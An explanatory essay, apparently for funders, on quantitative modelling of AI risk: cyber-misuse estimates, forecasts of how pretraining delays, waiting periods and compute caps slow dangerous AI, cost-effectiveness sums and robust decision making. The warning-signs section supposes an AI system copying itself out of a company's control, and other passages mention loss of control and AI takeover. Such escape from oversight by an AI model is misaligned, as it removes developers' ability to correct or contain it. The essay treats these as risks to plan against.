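In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI, and significantly higher still with a system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases. Of 14 attack tactics, AI helped most with gaining access, running code and causing the damage, though how much it helped varied a lot.

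The cyber paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet, and its methods support that advice. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the researchers used language models playing invented specialists, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The simulated specialists' probabilities were close to the human ones, but they often expected much smaller increases in attackers, attempts and damage. The gap between the two groups' estimates of total risk grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable AI, which matters most to a funder planning several years ahead.

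### Checks and blind spots

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to each of the three. In other tests, the simulated specialists' estimates rose with AI capability, changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger, and closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

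These checks are encouraging, but they only test whether the estimates are plausible and consistent. They can't show that the estimates match real attacks, because there is little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused. The method does allow such a test later. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, the model needs correcting. The same statistics might not contradict a rating of "high importance".

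Several simplifications probably make the estimates too low. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average attack but leave out the spread between ordinary attacks and the worst ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this understates total damage when a few extreme events cause most of it, and recommend modelling those events separately. A funder worried about catastrophe would need that separate model before relying on these estimates.

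They also leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In one, 100 attackers each make one attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success, and in the other, 300 attackers each make one attempt with a 10 per cent chance. The average number of successful attacks across the two futures is 16, but multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average chance of success (6 per cent) gives only 12.

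Missing routes can distort the value of a defence as well. If attackers can use either of two independent routes, then

chance of success = 1 − (1 − P1)(1 − P2)

where P1 and P2 are the chances that each route works. With chances of 30 and 20 per cent, the result is 44 per cent. Blocking both routes would bring it to zero in the model, even if attackers could find a third. Modellers can add a term for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Their models may therefore overrate defences that block the routes on the list.

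The method is also meant for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. Loss of control is harder to model because the risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is no baseline to start from.

### What six weeks of delay achieves

A different kind of model gives an estimate for a real intervention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading AI developer, argued that AI capabilities should improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

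One of those steps concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

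The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled such a delay and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A panel using a five-point scale might well give the same delay a 4 or a 5.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work. Its central assumption is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, first by writing code and later by choosing good experiments. Delaying one training run while research continues barely slows this loop.

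A rough calculation shows what the small number implies. If the only effect were slower research during those six weeks, then

delay = 42 days × share of research speed lost

and a result of 2 to 3 days means a loss of about 5 to 7 per cent. Somebody who thinks the missing model would have mattered more, and puts the loss at 25 per cent, should expect a delay of about ten days. The two of them now disagree about one quantity, and Anthropic could measure it by comparing its researchers' progress with and without a new model.

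The estimate covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, not the better security and alignment that were the main reasons for waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If the company uses the six weeks well, that time could be worth much more than the 2 or 3 days. A rater who gives the delay a 5 might mean either benefit, and nobody could tell which from the score.

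### Comparing ways to slow down

The same group has estimated the effect of other actions, including a waiting period before a company may use a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. Another action is a limit on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes applying such a limit to capabilities research.

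| Action | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| At most 15% of compute for capabilities research | About a year | The rapid progress that follows once AI automates AI research |

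The rows aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ, but the last delay is more than a hundred times as long as the first, a difference that ratings from 1 to 5 can't show. These cases are also optimistic. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers would carry on with the best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. However, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement shows that others can reproduce the model's results but is only weak evidence that those results are right.

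An estimate of delay isn't enough to decide which policy to support. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the compute limit about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since the limit slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-term benefits. If one were much easier to bring about, they would push for that one.

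The model's inputs are also open to dispute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the version current in February 2026, which had 33 parameters, or adjustable inputs, and produced results that were extremely sensitive to one of them, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's alternative has eight parameters. More detail can make a model more accurate, but also harder to understand and more likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

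Forecasts from different versions of a model can differ by years. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. That shift is hundreds of times longer than the delay of 2 to 3 days, but the smaller figure can still be meaningful because it is the difference between the forecast dates with and without the pretraining delay. If a change to the model moves both dates by the same amount, that difference stays the same.

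Part of the change, though, came from a lower forecast of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated. That speed-up also affects how much a delay matters. The estimate would be more convincing if the group published it for a range of speed-ups and somebody repeated it in METR's simpler model.

### From days to dollars

A funder also needs to know what a delay costs to bring about and how much harm it prevents. For a campaign to change the law, a simple cost-effectiveness model is

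benefit per dollar = added chance of success × days of delay × harm prevented per day / cost

Two hypothetical campaigns each cost $2 million. One raises the chance of a 60-day waiting period by 5 percentage points, and the other raises the chance of the compute limit by 1 point. If the policies would cause delays of 120 and 365 days respectively, the campaigns' expected gains are 6 days and 3.65 days, so the first is the better buy. If the second raised the chance by 2 points, its expected gain would be 7.3 days, making it the better buy. Nobody can predict legislation to within a percentage point, and a model of AI progress doesn't help estimate these changes in probability.

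The value of an extra day is just as uncertain. Amodei, quoted by Gould and Bostock, writes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement. Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a lasting policy in place. On that view, most of a day's value depends on what governments do with it.

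The value of a day of delay may cancel out when a funder compares two campaigns for delay, but not when the alternative is better cyber defence. Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose the top of the plausible range for each of the benefit's three factors is ten times the bottom. If the errors are independent and spread evenly around the best guess on a logarithmic scale, the top of the range for the product of the factors is about 54 (10 to the power of √3) times the bottom. With a best guess of $10 million, the prevented harm could then be anywhere from about $1.4 million to $73 million. Projects with best guesses of $10 million and $20 million would be hard to tell apart, but one at $1 billion would stand out clearly from both.

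### Why AI is harder to test than a river

When inputs are this uncertain, it makes sense to look for plans that work across many possible input values instead of calculating one best answer. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making for this reason. The paper examines AI developers' published rules for when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha argues that these rules have clear triggers inside each company but focus on prevention and don't prepare organizations to respond together when prevention fails.

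The paper proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would choose scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Reviewers could then look for gaps. For example, a cloud provider's plan might depend on hearing about a stolen model within an hour, while the developer's plan allows three days to report it. Each plan might look sound on its own, but reviewers could find the conflict by comparing them, without running a simulation or estimating probabilities.

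Companies have reason to keep such plans vague, since precise commitments limit what they can do under competitive pressure. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The registry could reveal badly matched plans, but not whether well-matched plans would work. Finding that out requires some model of what happens next, and modelling AI differs from modelling water in several ways.

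**Models of AI risk have to rely on expert judgement where river models can use known laws.** Analysts may disagree about future rainfall, but they know that water released from one reservoir has to go somewhere. No comparable rule connects an AI system's benchmark score to the number of attacks, or its coding skill to the speed of research. Experts have to judge those links themselves, so disagreements about AI are often about how these factors affect one another as well as about future events.

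**The actors respond to the policy.** In water planning, users adapt to new rules, but the weather doesn't. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that developers could game such a limit. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. Other countries' responses matter too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. The US lead would still shrink if Chinese companies slowed less than US ones.

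**There is less time to learn.** London's flood planners still had decades to act after they brought their deadline forward. Mengesha points out that with AI, shorter response times and more severe harm make it hard for institutions to learn from experience as they did in older fields. If a dangerous ability appeared six months after the first warning, a law that takes 18 months to pass would come too late. It would have to be passed beforehand, with a trigger that activates it.

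Warning signs are harder to interpret for AI than for a reservoir, which engineers can measure every day. An AI system might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, and Mengesha notes that existing policies have no explicit response to such an ambiguous case. Tests can also raise false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones will raise 67 alarms, of which 49 are false. Officials may start to ignore the test, or developers may press for a less strict one.

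**Some failures are irreversible.** The Inland Empire's agency chose a plan that exceeded its cost limit in 25 of 200 futures, because it could recover from an expensive drought and revise the plan. Nobody would accept that failure rate if failure meant human extinction. An acceptable plan would have to fail far less often, and showing that it does would require good estimates of extreme events, which the cyber models leave out.

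### Stress-testing one pathway

Defenders of robust decision making can reply that the method was designed for people who disagree about models, and that RAND applied it to terrorism insurance, where attackers and a future Congress could both react. Analysts could test a waiting period in both the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model. If the waiting period gained several months in both, the differences between the models would matter little for that decision. If it gained months in only one, the analysts would know which assumptions to examine.

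The reply is most convincing for a narrow choice. Return to the invented cyberattack that causes $190 million in harm a year with AI, and compare two defences:

- A filter on AI systems halves the chance that attackers can run their code, but some attackers switch to an unfiltered system.
- Better backups reduce the damage from every successful attack by 30 per cent.

If a share x of attackers switch, the filter cuts the harm by 50 × (1 − x) per cent, so it beats the backups when x is below 40 per cent. The number of attackers, the attempts they make and the initial damage don't affect this comparison, because they multiply the harm equally under both defences. Two experts whose estimates of total harm differ tenfold can therefore agree on which defence to choose, as long as they agree on whether fewer than 40 per cent of attackers would switch.

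The effectiveness of the filter is uncertain too. If f is the share of successful attacks it would prevent when nobody switches, and b is the share of damage that backups prevent, the filter is better when

x < 1 − b / f

If the filter prevents only 40 per cent of successful attacks, the break-even share drops from 40 to 25 per cent. An institute could measure f in a small trial and estimate x by watching how attackers behave after a similar filter goes into use. It could also calculate how much each defence would add to the other, since a real funder may be able to afford both.

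Like the large models, this small one can omit routes to harm. It leaves out the possibility that criminals respond to better backups by stealing data and threatening to publish it. An expert on ransomware would probably notice the omission and could fix it in an afternoon. Building a model that compares the filter with theoretical alignment research would take much longer, because nobody has yet worked out the steps by which a theorem would help prevent a disaster.
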